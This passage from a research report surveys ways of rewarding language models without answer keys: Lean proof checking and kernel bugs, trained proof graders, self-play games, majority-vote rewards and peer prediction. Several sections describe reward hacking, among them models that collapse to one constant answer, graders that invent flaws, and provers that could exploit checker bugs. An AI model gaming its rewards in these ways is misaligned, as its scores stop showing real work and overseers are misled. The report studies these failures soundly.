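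An imperfect filter can still work, but its errors are hard to notice. Pu and colleagues let a growing share of the failed programs into the third configuration's training. With 5 per cent admitted, test accuracy stayed at 0.67, although the gap between reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 0.65 with 20 per cent admitted, but only 0.004 with 40 per cent. The average over a broader set of tests at 40 per cent was 0.329, slightly above its starting value, so a designer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse. Even 5 per cent was not reliably safe. When the researchers trained with the strict filter for 150 steps and then relaxed it to admit 5 per cent, accuracy at step 500 was 0.48, compared with 0.69 for a run that kept the strict filter.

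### What a checker certifies

A program can mark an exercise that has a definite answer, but the exercise may still fail to capture what its designer wanted. In the program-writing tasks in Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues hide some of the test cases so that the solver cannot pass by listing the outputs it has seen. But the tests cover only a few inputs, so a program can pass every hidden test and still behave differently from the intended program on other inputs. Success on the marked exercises also doesn't guarantee every related skill. The general-purpose model improved greatly at mathematics, but its score on one standard test of writing Python functions fell from 73.2 to 71.3.

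A formal proof avoids the problem of limited test cases because it can cover infinitely many cases at once. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are too many steps for a person. In Lean, one of the languages used for this, a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof.

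The kernel checks that a proof proves its formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. A natural way to write the theorem in Lean uses Lean's type of natural numbers, which includes zero. The resulting statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as well-formed.

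In that case Lean would at least reject any proof. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous for training, because a proof of it would earn the reward. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these papers does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that Lean had checked the code could easily assume so. For one paper on a conjecture open since 1960, the main theorem in the code is a corollary, not the conjecture itself.

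Checking a statement can take a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's statement in Lean depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author knew of nobody who had carefully checked them all.

A Lean proof also does not guarantee that the written argument it came from is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with an AI system's Lean translation of it, and found that the two do not correspond. The AI system can change the argument during translation until Lean accepts it, so the formal theorem is proved but the written proof may still contain an error. A reward based on Lean therefore measures success at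 proving formal statements, and provides little evidence of whether a model explains its reasoning correctly in English.

### A proof too long for people to check

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was an unusually good case for a checker because its formal statement was already settled. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians added the statement to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, well before anyone had a proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude.

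No one could read that much in a day, but *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how Lean's users confirmed the proof by the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. The communities wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. The checkers used an inert copy so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

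These checks also test whether a proof adds its conclusion as an extra assumption, one of the "cheats" that Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, says readers must rule out. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Mathematicians knew that the proof was correct while they were still working out how to explain it. Rubinstein's 22 November draft of a version for human readers still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

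The rules for accepting a step in a proof, like the rules of Go, stay the same however strong the prover becomes. But a human referee would find proofs harder to assess as they became longer and stranger.

The software that applies the rules can still have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The proof was invalid, but both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as evidence against relying on independent checkers, and knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel had missed.

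Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), drew a different conclusion in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The false proof depended on two unrelated bugs, one in the kernel and one in a week-old version of nanoda. The current version of nanoda no longer had the bug, and Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after receiving the report. This supports using several up-to-date checkers, though it also shows that two checkers can fail together.

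*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that comes with a mathematical proof of its own consistency, assuming standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under close human supervision. A translated version guards against faults in the software that runs con-leche, and both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

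More capable AI therefore puts pressure on a proof checker by finding its bugs faster. A prover that happened on such a bug during training would be rewarded for a false proof and learn to exploit the bug again. As of December 2026, this worry was theoretical. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) having seen no AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to. Bugs are also easier to deal with than a judge's weaknesses, because developers can fix the program and recheck every old proof.

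### Answers taken from documents

Most questions can't be written as a program or a formal statement. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extended self-play to some of them by taking the answers from documents. The task-setter reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The solver answers without seeing the passage, and a program compares the two answers.

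SPICE rewards the task-setter most when the solver succeeds half the time. A question that the solver gets right once in eight attempts receives a reward of about 0.37, whereas Absolute Zero's formula would give 0.875. With a four-billion-parameter model, SPICE raised the average score on mathematics and general reasoning tests from 35.8 to 44.9 per cent using its own formula, and to 40.7 using Absolute Zero's.

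SPICE also did better than two other self-play methods, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, on all four models that Liu and colleagues trained. On the same four-billion-parameter model, Absolute Zero scored 40.7 and R-Zero, which writes questions without documents, scored 39.5. In a more direct test of the documents' value, SPICE scored 43.9 with them and 40.7 without them.

The documents provide some ground truth, but it is less reliable than a program's output. The comparison program checks only whether the solver's answer matches the task-setter's. If the passage is wrong, or the task-setter misreads it, the solver earns its reward for reproducing the mistake. Later in training, the task-setter also writes questions that go beyond the text. From a passage about the solar system, it invented an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star, and asked for the distance to the star. The answer, 149.6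 million kilometres, came from the passage, but the moon's distance in the question did not. The calculation gives about 149.7 million, so the numbers happen to fit, but the comparison program did not check that.

This makes one of SPICE's measures of progress ambiguous. When Liu and colleagues tested successive task-setters against a fixed solver, the solver's success rate fell from 55 to 35 per cent. They attribute the fall to harder questions, but more errors in the answer key would also lower the rate. The improvement on outside tests is better evidence, because the task-setter did not supply their answers.

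### A trained grader for written proofs

Faulty reasoning can also lead to a correct final answer, and many mathematical problems ask for a proof rather than a final answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Under this report's definitions, the grader is a judge because its grades are opinions and can be wrong, but human experts anchored it at several points.

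Experts first marked a sample of proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal flaws. The grader wrote a critique of each proof and gave a mark, and its reward was 1 minus the distance between its mark and the expert's. It could therefore get full reward for giving a flawed proof the right mark while inventing the flaw. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second grader, trained on experts' assessments of the critiques, to check whether the alleged errors were real. They multiplied the two scores, so a correct mark with a baseless critique received no reward. By the second grader's assessment, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

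The first grader then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs and assess them. Previously, the model had tended to call its own proofs correct even when the grader easily found errors. The new reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof and 0.24 to an honest and accurate self-assessment, so admitting a flaw earned a higher reward than leaving it out.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the grader needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues had the grader examine each new proof many times and the second grader check any errors it reported. A proof with enough confirmed criticisms received the lowest mark the grader had given it, and a proof in which no examination found a genuine error received 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely. In quality checks, its marks agreed well with theirs.

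If the grader misses an error, the proof earns full marks and then trains the next grader to overlook the same error. Something similar happened in Zhou's experiment, where the small model that judged its own mathematics answers came to accept nearly everything. Shao and colleagues' grader started from expert marks and examined each proof repeatedly, which should slow this process but doesn't rule it out.

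The results on competition problems suggest that it had not happened there. Human experts marked the model's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human participant scored 90. The proofs of the fully solved problems had also passed all 64 of the grader's checks. Shao and colleagues' comparison with rival models on 91 easier problems is weaker evidence, because their own grader marked the answers and the winning model had trained to satisfy it.

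## Games invented to train a different skill

When no checker exists for a skill, a designer can train a model on a substitute game with rules as strict as those of Go. The rules ensure that the score records the winner correctly, but not that whatever makes the model win more often also makes it better at the intended skill. The link between winning and the skill is a conjecture, and testing it takes evidence from outside the game.

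### Small games and mathematics tests

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) trained language models on three zero-sum games in the hope of improving their general reasoning. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn Poker, each player gets one card from a three-card deck and bets on having the higher one. In Simple Negotiation, players trade resources that each values differently, and whoever gains more value wins. One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the reasoning itself is not rewarded.

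Some roles are easier than others, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracts it from the result. If the first player has averaged 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its general reasoning scores fell from 44 to 40 per cent, although the rules still identified every winner correctly.

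With the correction, a four-billion-parameter model's average on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent, and an eight-billion-parameter model's rose from 39.5 to 49.6. Training on Kuhn Poker alone, a very simple game, gave the smaller model most of its gain, raising its average to 43.4. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its average to only 39.7. Nearly all the test answers were marked against answer keys, so there is little doubt that the scores rose, but the cause is disputed.

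Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never changed. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, a Google model, the win rate rose from 0 per cent at step 16 to 62.5 per cent at step 384, but reasoning improved less than it did with self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit a static opponent. In self-play the opponent changed along with the model, which won 51 to 52 per cent of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. The win rates alone don't show whether either model was really improving, because an improving model would also beat a fixed opponent more often, and a model cycling through strategies could also win about half its games against recent versions. The larger gains on reasoning tests are better evidence for self-play.

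To explain the gain, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for reasoning habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions, while expected-value calculation appeared in 78 per cent of the games and 28 per cent of the solutions. Comparing the likely results of folding and calling is plausibly good practice for mathematics. But finding a habit in both places does not show that it came from the games, because language models are trained on a great deal of case-by-case reasoning before they play poker.

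Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, object that rewarding wins gives the same credit to a rule of thumb like "King beats Queen" as to a calculation of expected value, although only the calculation is useful elsewhere. When they reran SPIRAL from its published code, the trained model scored 45 per cent on the AMC-23 competition problems and the untrained model 50. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6. The set has only 40 problems, so five points is a difference of two answers, and one rerun can't overturn an average over eight tests. Feng and colleagues' own method reached 60 per cent. GPT-4 graded how abstract the reasoning was and how it developed during the game, so the reward depended partly on a model's judgement as well as on the result of the game.

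### A hidden role in a writing game

Substitute games would be most valuable for skills that have no answer key, such as writing. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpyRL, which turns a writing task into a party game. Five copies of a model do the same task, such as summarising a government report. Four copies, the civilians, see the whole text, while the fifth, the spy, sees a version with 20 per cent masked. All five then read one another's work and vote on who the spy is.

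As a voter, a player earns 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise. As a writer, a player does better by attracting fewer votes. If the spy receives *S* votes, a particular civilian *m* votes, and the four civilians *A* votes on average, then

spy's reward = −β(*S* − *A*),

civilian's reward = (β/4)(*S* − *A*) − λ(*m* − *A*),

where β and λ are positive constants. The five rewards add up to zero.

Only the voters' reward is verifiable, though Wang and colleagues describe both rewards that way. The program chose the spy, so it can check whether a vote was right. The writers' reward depends on the votes, which are opinions, and the paper's pseudocode labels it "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors". The voters are therefore judges, but the game can measure their accuracy and train them to improve it. On a mathematics test, alternating between training the writers and the voters raised accuracy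 from 68.2 to 79.5 per cent, while training the writers against frozen voters raised it only to 72.3.

Judgements from evaluators outside the game are good evidence that the writing improved. GPT-4o preferred the trained four-billion-parameter model's summaries to the untrained model's in 73.9 per cent of comparisons. Ten doctoral students ranked anonymised stories for 400 prompts and placed the trained model's story above the untrained model's for 80 per cent of the prompts from one collection and 85 per cent from another.

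It is less clear how much the hidden role contributed. The instructions for the story game tell the writers to include subtext, a turning point and fresh imagery, and tell the voters to suspect stories that are shallow or clichéd. The designers' own idea of good writing therefore entered through the prompts, and Wang and colleagues report no comparison without it. They did remove the spy from the mathematics version, and final accuracy fell from 79.5 to 71.6, so the role mattered there. For stories, SpyRL did about as well as a more conventional method. It won 48 to 49 per cent of comparisons with a model trained on scores that GPT-4o gave using written criteria, and it avoided about $900 in judging costs.

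### Rewarding critics for other players' progress

Sui and Hooi (2026), in *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, apply a similar idea to criticism with a method called CoNL. Four copies of a model answer a question, compare the answers in pairs and criticise them. They then revise their own answers and compare the revised versions. A statistical model converts the comparisons into a quality score *V* for each answer, chosen so that

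P(answer *a* is preferred to answer *b*) = exp(*V*ₐ) / (exp(*V*ₐ) + exp(*V*_b)).

A critic's reward for each answer it criticised is the rise in that answer's score, *V*, or zero if the score fell. In one conversation, a critic noticed a counting error, the author corrected it, and the answer's score rose from 0.43 to 0.71, so the critic's reward was 0.28. The reward for an answer is its final score, and the reward for a final comparison is higher when it matches the majority. Initial comparisons are not rewarded, because a critic could otherwise mark answers down at the start to make later progress look larger.

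CoNL's arithmetic is exact, but its inputs are the copies' opinions of one another. It also measures only relative progress. Adding the same number to every *V* leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so if all four answers improve equally, the comparisons may stay the same and the critics earn nothing. When an answer rises, everyone who criticised it gets the same credit, including a critic whose comment was useless.

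Even so, CoNL worked well on problems with answer keys, though Sui and Hooi used the keys only for evaluation. An eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 70.5 to 87.1 per cent. The same conversation with a majority-vote reward reached 78.8 per cent, and CoNL without the critics' reward reached 83.5. Criticism and revision corrected 82.4 per cent of the wrong answers on DeepMath and spoiled 3.1 per cent of the right ones. On the harder AIME 2025 competition problems, they corrected 41.2 per cent and spoiled 9.4 per cent. The model trained on the benchmark problems themselves, without their answers, so the gains may be smaller on new problems.

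These results show that the copies' opinions can track the truth where an error is easy to recognise once someone points it out. Pointing out a weakness in a poem doesn't make it obvious in the same way. The version of *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* accepted at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, extends the tests to creative writing, health advice and research planning, and reports that CoNL beat other methods that use no labelled answers. On a task like creative writing, the reliability of that result depends on the evaluators' taste.

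### The argument for transfer

The case for training on a substitute game needs five premises:

1. The score correctly records who won.
2. The model wins more often because it plays better, and not because it has found a weakness in its opponents or the voters.
3. Playing better requires the skill the designer wants.
4. The model uses that skill outside the game.
5. The game does not also teach habits that do more harm than the skill does good.

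The rules can secure only the first of these. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, illustrate how far an exact score can be from the goal. Their system rewards one model for writing a question and a hint that together change another model's mind. The reward is the average, over the words of the second model's unaided answer, of

log P(word without the hint) − log P(word with the hint).

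A program can compute exactly how much a hint shifts the answer, but a misleading hint can shift it as much as a helpful one. Huang and colleagues prove that the method improves answers, but their proof assumes that answers written with hints are mostly better. They also had to add penalties for long hints and repetitive questions.

An imagined round of SpyRL shows how the argument can fail while every winner is correct. Suppose the prompt mentions a lighthouse, a letter, a missing brother and a storm, and the writers have learned to open every story by listing all four. The spy cannot do this because the storm was masked. One civilian writes a better story that leaves the reader to infer the storm. The spy receives three votes, this civilian two and the other civilians none. The civilians' average is 0.5, so with β = λ = 1 the spy's reward is −2.5, the best writer gets −0.875, and each civilian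 who listed the details gets 1.125, which makes the lists more common as training continues.

More training for the voters would make this worse, because they earn their reward by finding the spy, and a missing detail is a more dependable clue than a dull sentence. They are told to suspect clichés, but training would reward them for ignoring that advice whenever another clue worked better. Looking for missing details can make the scores misleading for stories. Under the same rules, it would do less harm with summaries, where missing details are relevant because a good summary has to cover the main points.

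The doctoral students' rankings suggest that nothing so damaging happened to SpyRL's stories. But Wang and colleagues did find that training on the mathematics version of the game made the model's stories worse. GPT-4o preferred them to the untrained model's in only 40.9 per cent of comparisons.

### Transfer, format or an existing skill

A higher score on an outside test may have a simpler explanation than transfer. The model may have learned the format, such as finishing its reasoning and marking its final answer clearly. It may also have already had the skill and started using it more often.

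SPIRAL's results give some reason to suspect both. Base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, gained 8.0 to 10.5 points. A Llama model that already followed instructions gained 2.0, and a DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason at length gained 1.4. Before self-play training, the four-billion-parameter model won 0.2 per cent of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash at Pig Dice, a dice game outside the training set. After training on tic-tac-toe, poker or negotiation alone, it won 97 to 99 per cent. The instruction-following version of the model won 97.6 per cent without any of this training. The gain was about the same whichever game the model practised, which suggests that it learned to make valid moves more than it learned about probability.

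Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, tested these explanations more directly. They had a language model invent 26 new zero-sum games in which fixed code assigns the rewards. A large model then played the games against itself. Smaller models first imitated the large model's reasoning and moves, then trained by self-play. The table gives average scores on 13 reasoning tests for two of the four models.

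| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 43.1 |
| Imitation of the new games, reasoning removed | 28.8 | 8.4 |
| Imitation of reasoning on problems outside games | 60.8 | 53.7 |
| Imitation of SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | 42.7 |
| Imitation of the new games | 62.5 | 47.9 |
| Imitation of the new games, then self-play | 64.9 | 48.8 |

Imitating moves without reasoning greatly lowered scores, so the game prompts and the answer format cannot explain the gains on their own. But training on reasoning about ordinary problems helped Qwen nearly as much as training on reasoning about games, and it helped Mistral more. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. Self-play, the only stage that rewards winning, added between 0.3 and 2.8 points across the four models.

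The content of the games seems to matter. With the same number of recorded games, Qwen's average rose from 59.1 when they came from 4 families of games to 63.5 when they came from 23. If the gains came only from a change of format, the variety of games should not matter much. The gains from imitation were also largest in logical deduction (28.5 points) and smallest in knowledge (6.7), which fits the skills the games exercise.

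A stricter test would keep the games and the written reasoning but assign wins at random. Any gain that remained could not come from learning to win. SPIRAL's random opponent is a weaker test because good play still beats it more often. To check whether the model had the skill before training, researchers could give the untrained model many attempts at each problem. If it eventually solved nearly everything the trained model solves, training would mostly have made an existing skill more reliable. For writing, readers would need to compare stories from several stages of training without knowing which stage each came from, because votes could reflect quality early on and later reflect a habit like listing the details of the prompt.

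## Agreement between a model's own answers as the score

A language model often gives different answers when it is asked the same question many times. On mathematics problems, the most common answer tends to be right more often than a single attempt. The majority-vote reward turns this into a training signal. The model answers a question perhaps 32 times, a program finds the most frequent final answer, and each attempt that reached it gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The method doesn't require a known correct answer, but the program must be able to tell when two answers are the same, which limits it to questions with short answers such as numbers.

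The attempts do not compete, since they all gain by agreeing. An opponent enters when another copy of the model chooses the questions.

### Questions that split the solver

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *R-Zero*, train two copies of a base model as task-setter and solver. The task-setter writes a mathematics question and the solver answers it ten times. If *s* is the share of attempts that gave the most common answer, the task-setter earns

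1 − 2|*s* − ½|,

less a penalty for writing similar questions. A question on which five attempts agree earns 1, one on which eight agree earns 0.4, and one on which all ten agree earns nothing. The trained task-setter then writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which between three and seven attempts agree. The solver trains on these with the majority vote as the answer key, and the next round begins.

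An even split is supposed to mark a question at the edge of the solver's ability. It can also come from an ambiguous question or from guessing, and the formula doesn't distinguish between these cases. Absolute Zero avoided the problem by running every exercise in Python, and a similar filter in *Survive or Collapse* kept training stable even with an agreement reward. R-Zero's filter can use only the solver's own votes.

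The task-setter therefore gets the highest reward for questions on which the majority vote is least reliable. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of three rounds and compared the majority answers with GPT-4o's. The share of correct labels fell from 79 per cent to 69 and then 63. Treating GPT-4o's answers as correct means that its mistakes would make some good labels look wrong, and any mistake it shared with the solver would make a bad label look right. The questions did get harder, however, since the first-round solver answered 59 per cent of the first set correctly and 47 per cent of the third. The vote was still informative in the third round, because 63 per cent of its labels were correct, while no solver tested on that set got more than 50.5 per cent right on its own.

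Training at first raised a four-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests, from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, but the average fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero for *J-Zero*, and performance peaked after two rounds. The worsening labels are an obvious possible cause, although neither paper isolates their effect. J-Zero replaces the vote with a judge that trains alongside the other two models, and the system was still improving after ten rounds. However, the judge started from a model that other researchers had trained to score answers, so the system did not generate all of its own feedback.

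### Why the leading answer grows

Wrong labels matter because the majority-vote reward strengthens whichever answer is ahead. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out by how much. Training of this kind usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for changing the model too much, and a constant β sets the weight of the penalty. Let π(*y*) be the current probability of a response *y* and π′(*y*) its probability after the update. The penalty is β times the average of log(π′(*y*)/π(*y*)) over the updated model's responses. At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so the quantity

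*r*(*y*) − β log(π′(*y*)/π(*y*))

is the same for every response. The reward *r* is 1 for responses with the leading answer and 0 for the rest. The update must therefore multiply the probability of the leading answer by e^(1/β) relative to everything else. If *p* is the leading answer's share before the update, its share afterwards is

*p*′ = *p*·e^(1/β) / (*p*·e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*).

Each full update multiplies the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) by e^(1/β), which is about 2.72 when β = 1. In the table, the leading answer starts at 40 per cent. The last column covers the case where this answer is wrong and the correct one starts at 30 per cent.

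| Full updates | Share of the leading answer | Share of the correct answer, if the leading one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The middle column is the same whether the leading answer is right or wrong, because the correct answer appears nowhere in the formula.

He and colleagues prove that *p* converges to 1 under two assumptions. The first is that the leading answer stays the same throughout training, which requires enough attempts per question that chance does not change the vote. The second is that each update raises *p* by at least some fixed fraction of the distance to *p*′, since real updates go only part of the way. They measure the penalty from the latest version of the model. If they measured it from the original model, the share in the example would stop at 0.64. This makes little difference in practice because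 β is usually tiny. One of the experiments described below used 0.001, which hardly restrains the model.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 attempts per step. The leading answer to each problem kept its lead, rising from between 7 and 15 per cent of the attempts to at least 98.5 per cent after 50 steps.

Strengthening a model's most common answer can greatly improve accuracy. Suppose the correct answer is the most common one on six questions out of ten, with half of the attempts, and gets a tenth of the attempts on the other four, where a wrong answer leads. A single attempt is then right 34 per cent of the time. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, it is right 60 per cent of the time. It has learned no new mathematics, and its accuracy cannot rise above that of the majority vote before training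 unless practice on one question changes the answers to another.

He et al. also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each of 25 problems separately. They rewarded confidence, measured by the average log-probability of the words in the model's own response, which they treat in their theory as closely related to the majority vote. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, right or wrong. On the other three, it changed two wrong answers to right ones and one right answer to a wrong one.

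### Early gains and later collapse

On larger problem sets, majority-vote rewards can at first work as well as rewards based on correct answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on three problem sets, once with each kind of reward, and tested it on competition problems outside the training sets. On two of the sets, majority-vote training essentially matched the best result from training on correct answers. On the hardest, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, it reached about 75 per cent of the accuracy that correct answers gave. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as before training, whichever set it was trained on.

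On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy. If every attempt at every question ends in "1", all attempts agree and earn the full reward. Learning to do this may be easier than learning to solve hard problems.

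He et al. found the same rise and fall with a smaller model on DAPO. They varied four training settings across five rewards based on agreement between the model's answers or on its confidence, and nearly every run eventually deteriorated. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewards that averaged confidence over the words led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict. The majority-vote reward was among the slowest to decline.

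He and colleagues attribute the collapse to sharpening on questions where the model's confidence is misplaced. The theorem alone does not predict the collapse, because it assumes that each question's leading answer never changes, in which case accuracy would level off at the accuracy of the original vote. A model that gives the same answer to every question has abandoned leading answers that were correct. The assumption held when the model trained on one problem at a time. With thousands of problems, every update changes parameters that all the questions share, and a behavior that raises agreement on one question can spread to the rest.

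One of Shafayat and colleagues' remedies supports this explanation. They stored the original model's majority-vote answers and used them as a fixed answer key. Training became much more stable, with about the same accuracy. Many of the stored answers were presumably wrong, but answering "1" to everything no longer earned a reward.

Shafayat and colleagues also trained on the easiest third of DAPO, choosing the problems on which the original model's attempts agreed most. This prevented a collapse through three passes over the data and brought accuracy close to that of training on the whole set with correct answers. R-Zero, by contrast, seeks out questions on which the solver's answers disagree. Another remedy was to stop training when accuracy peaked. Shafayat and colleagues could locate the peak with just 1 per cent of the problems, but they needed the correct answers to those problems, so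 this method requires some ground truth.

### Small sets and training at test time

The majority vote is safer when the model trains on few questions. He and colleagues ran 600 training steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more began to earn rewards for wrong answers. When He and colleagues repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

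A likely reason is that the learning signal runs out. Once all the attempts at a question agree, they earn the same reward and the question stops changing the model. This happens quickly with 32 questions, whereas a large collection keeps supplying questions on which the attempts disagree. He and colleagues also found that the model moved less far from its original behaviour when it trained on fewer problems.

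This makes the method suitable for test-time training, in which a model trains on the test questions without seeing their answers. On 40 problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, He and colleagues' model improved without collapsing, and it also improved on problems from a different competition. Shafayat and colleagues tried test-time training on several test sets and compared the result with a majority vote of the untrained model's answers, a more demanding baseline. The trained model's majority vote was somewhat more accurate, especially on the larger sets.

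A stranger result came from training on 32 problems that He and colleagues chose because the model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the training labels was correct, yet the model's scores on other competition problems rose. The improvement may have come from better formatting or a more decisive way of working, and so may some of the early gains in the larger experiments.

He and colleagues propose using the collapse as a measurement. Across seven models, those that lasted longer before collapsing under the majority-vote reward also gained more from later training on correct answers. They describe this test as needing no correct answers, but they date the collapse to the step at which the reward's accuracy falls below 1 per cent, and they define that accuracy by comparison with the correct answers. A designer without an answer key would need some other sign of collapse.

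### Paying for reports that nobody can verify

Economists have studied a similar problem in peer prediction, a family of methods for paying people for reports that nobody can check. Suppose two readers each judge whether 100 essays are good or bad. Both privately judge the same 60 good and the same 20 bad. They disagree about the other 20, and each judges ten of those good.

If each reader earns 1 whenever their reports match, honest readers average 0.80 per essay. A reader who alone switches to always saying "good" would earn only 0.70, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if both always say "good", each earns 1 without reading anything, and that is an equilibrium too. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's original 2005 method used a more refined payment than simple agreement, but according to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), it still had an equilibrium in which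 reporters ignored what they knew and earned strictly more than by telling the truth.

Dasgupta and Ghosh avoided this problem in 2013 by comparing reports across tasks. A reader earns 1 for matching the other reader's report on the same essay and loses 1 if their report on one essay matches the other's report on a different essay. Honest readers each find 70 per cent of the essays good, so they match on unrelated essays with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Their average payment is 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. The table also gives the payment for other strategies.

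| What the readers do | Match on the same essay | Match on different essays | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Both always say "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always says "good" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Both say the opposite of what they think | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Both say "good" if the essay is longer than average, as half of them are | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

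A constant answer now earns nothing, because it matches just as well on unrelated essays. Dasgupta and Ghosh's method covers reports with two options and assumes that the readers' opinions are positively correlated. Shnayder and colleagues extended it to more options in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). For each pair of possible opinions *a* and *b*, let

Δ(*a*, *b*) = P(*a*, *b*) − P(*a*)P(*b*),

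which is positive if one reader's *a* makes the other's *b* more likely than usual. The extended method treats two reports as matching whenever their Δ is positive. In the essay example, Δ is 0.11 for two "goods" and for two "bads", and the two values add up to the honest payment of 0.22. Under this method, no equilibrium pays more than honesty, and honesty pays strictly more than reporting without looking.

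The designer has to know the signs of Δ or estimate them from many reports. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the condition for honesty to be strictly best: no two rows and no two columns of the table of signs are identical. If "good" and "excellent" go together with exactly the same opinions from the other reader, both earn the same payment, and a reader loses nothing by swapping one for the other. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) explains other versions, which pay the mutual information between the two sets of reports, a general measure of how much one set reveals about the other.

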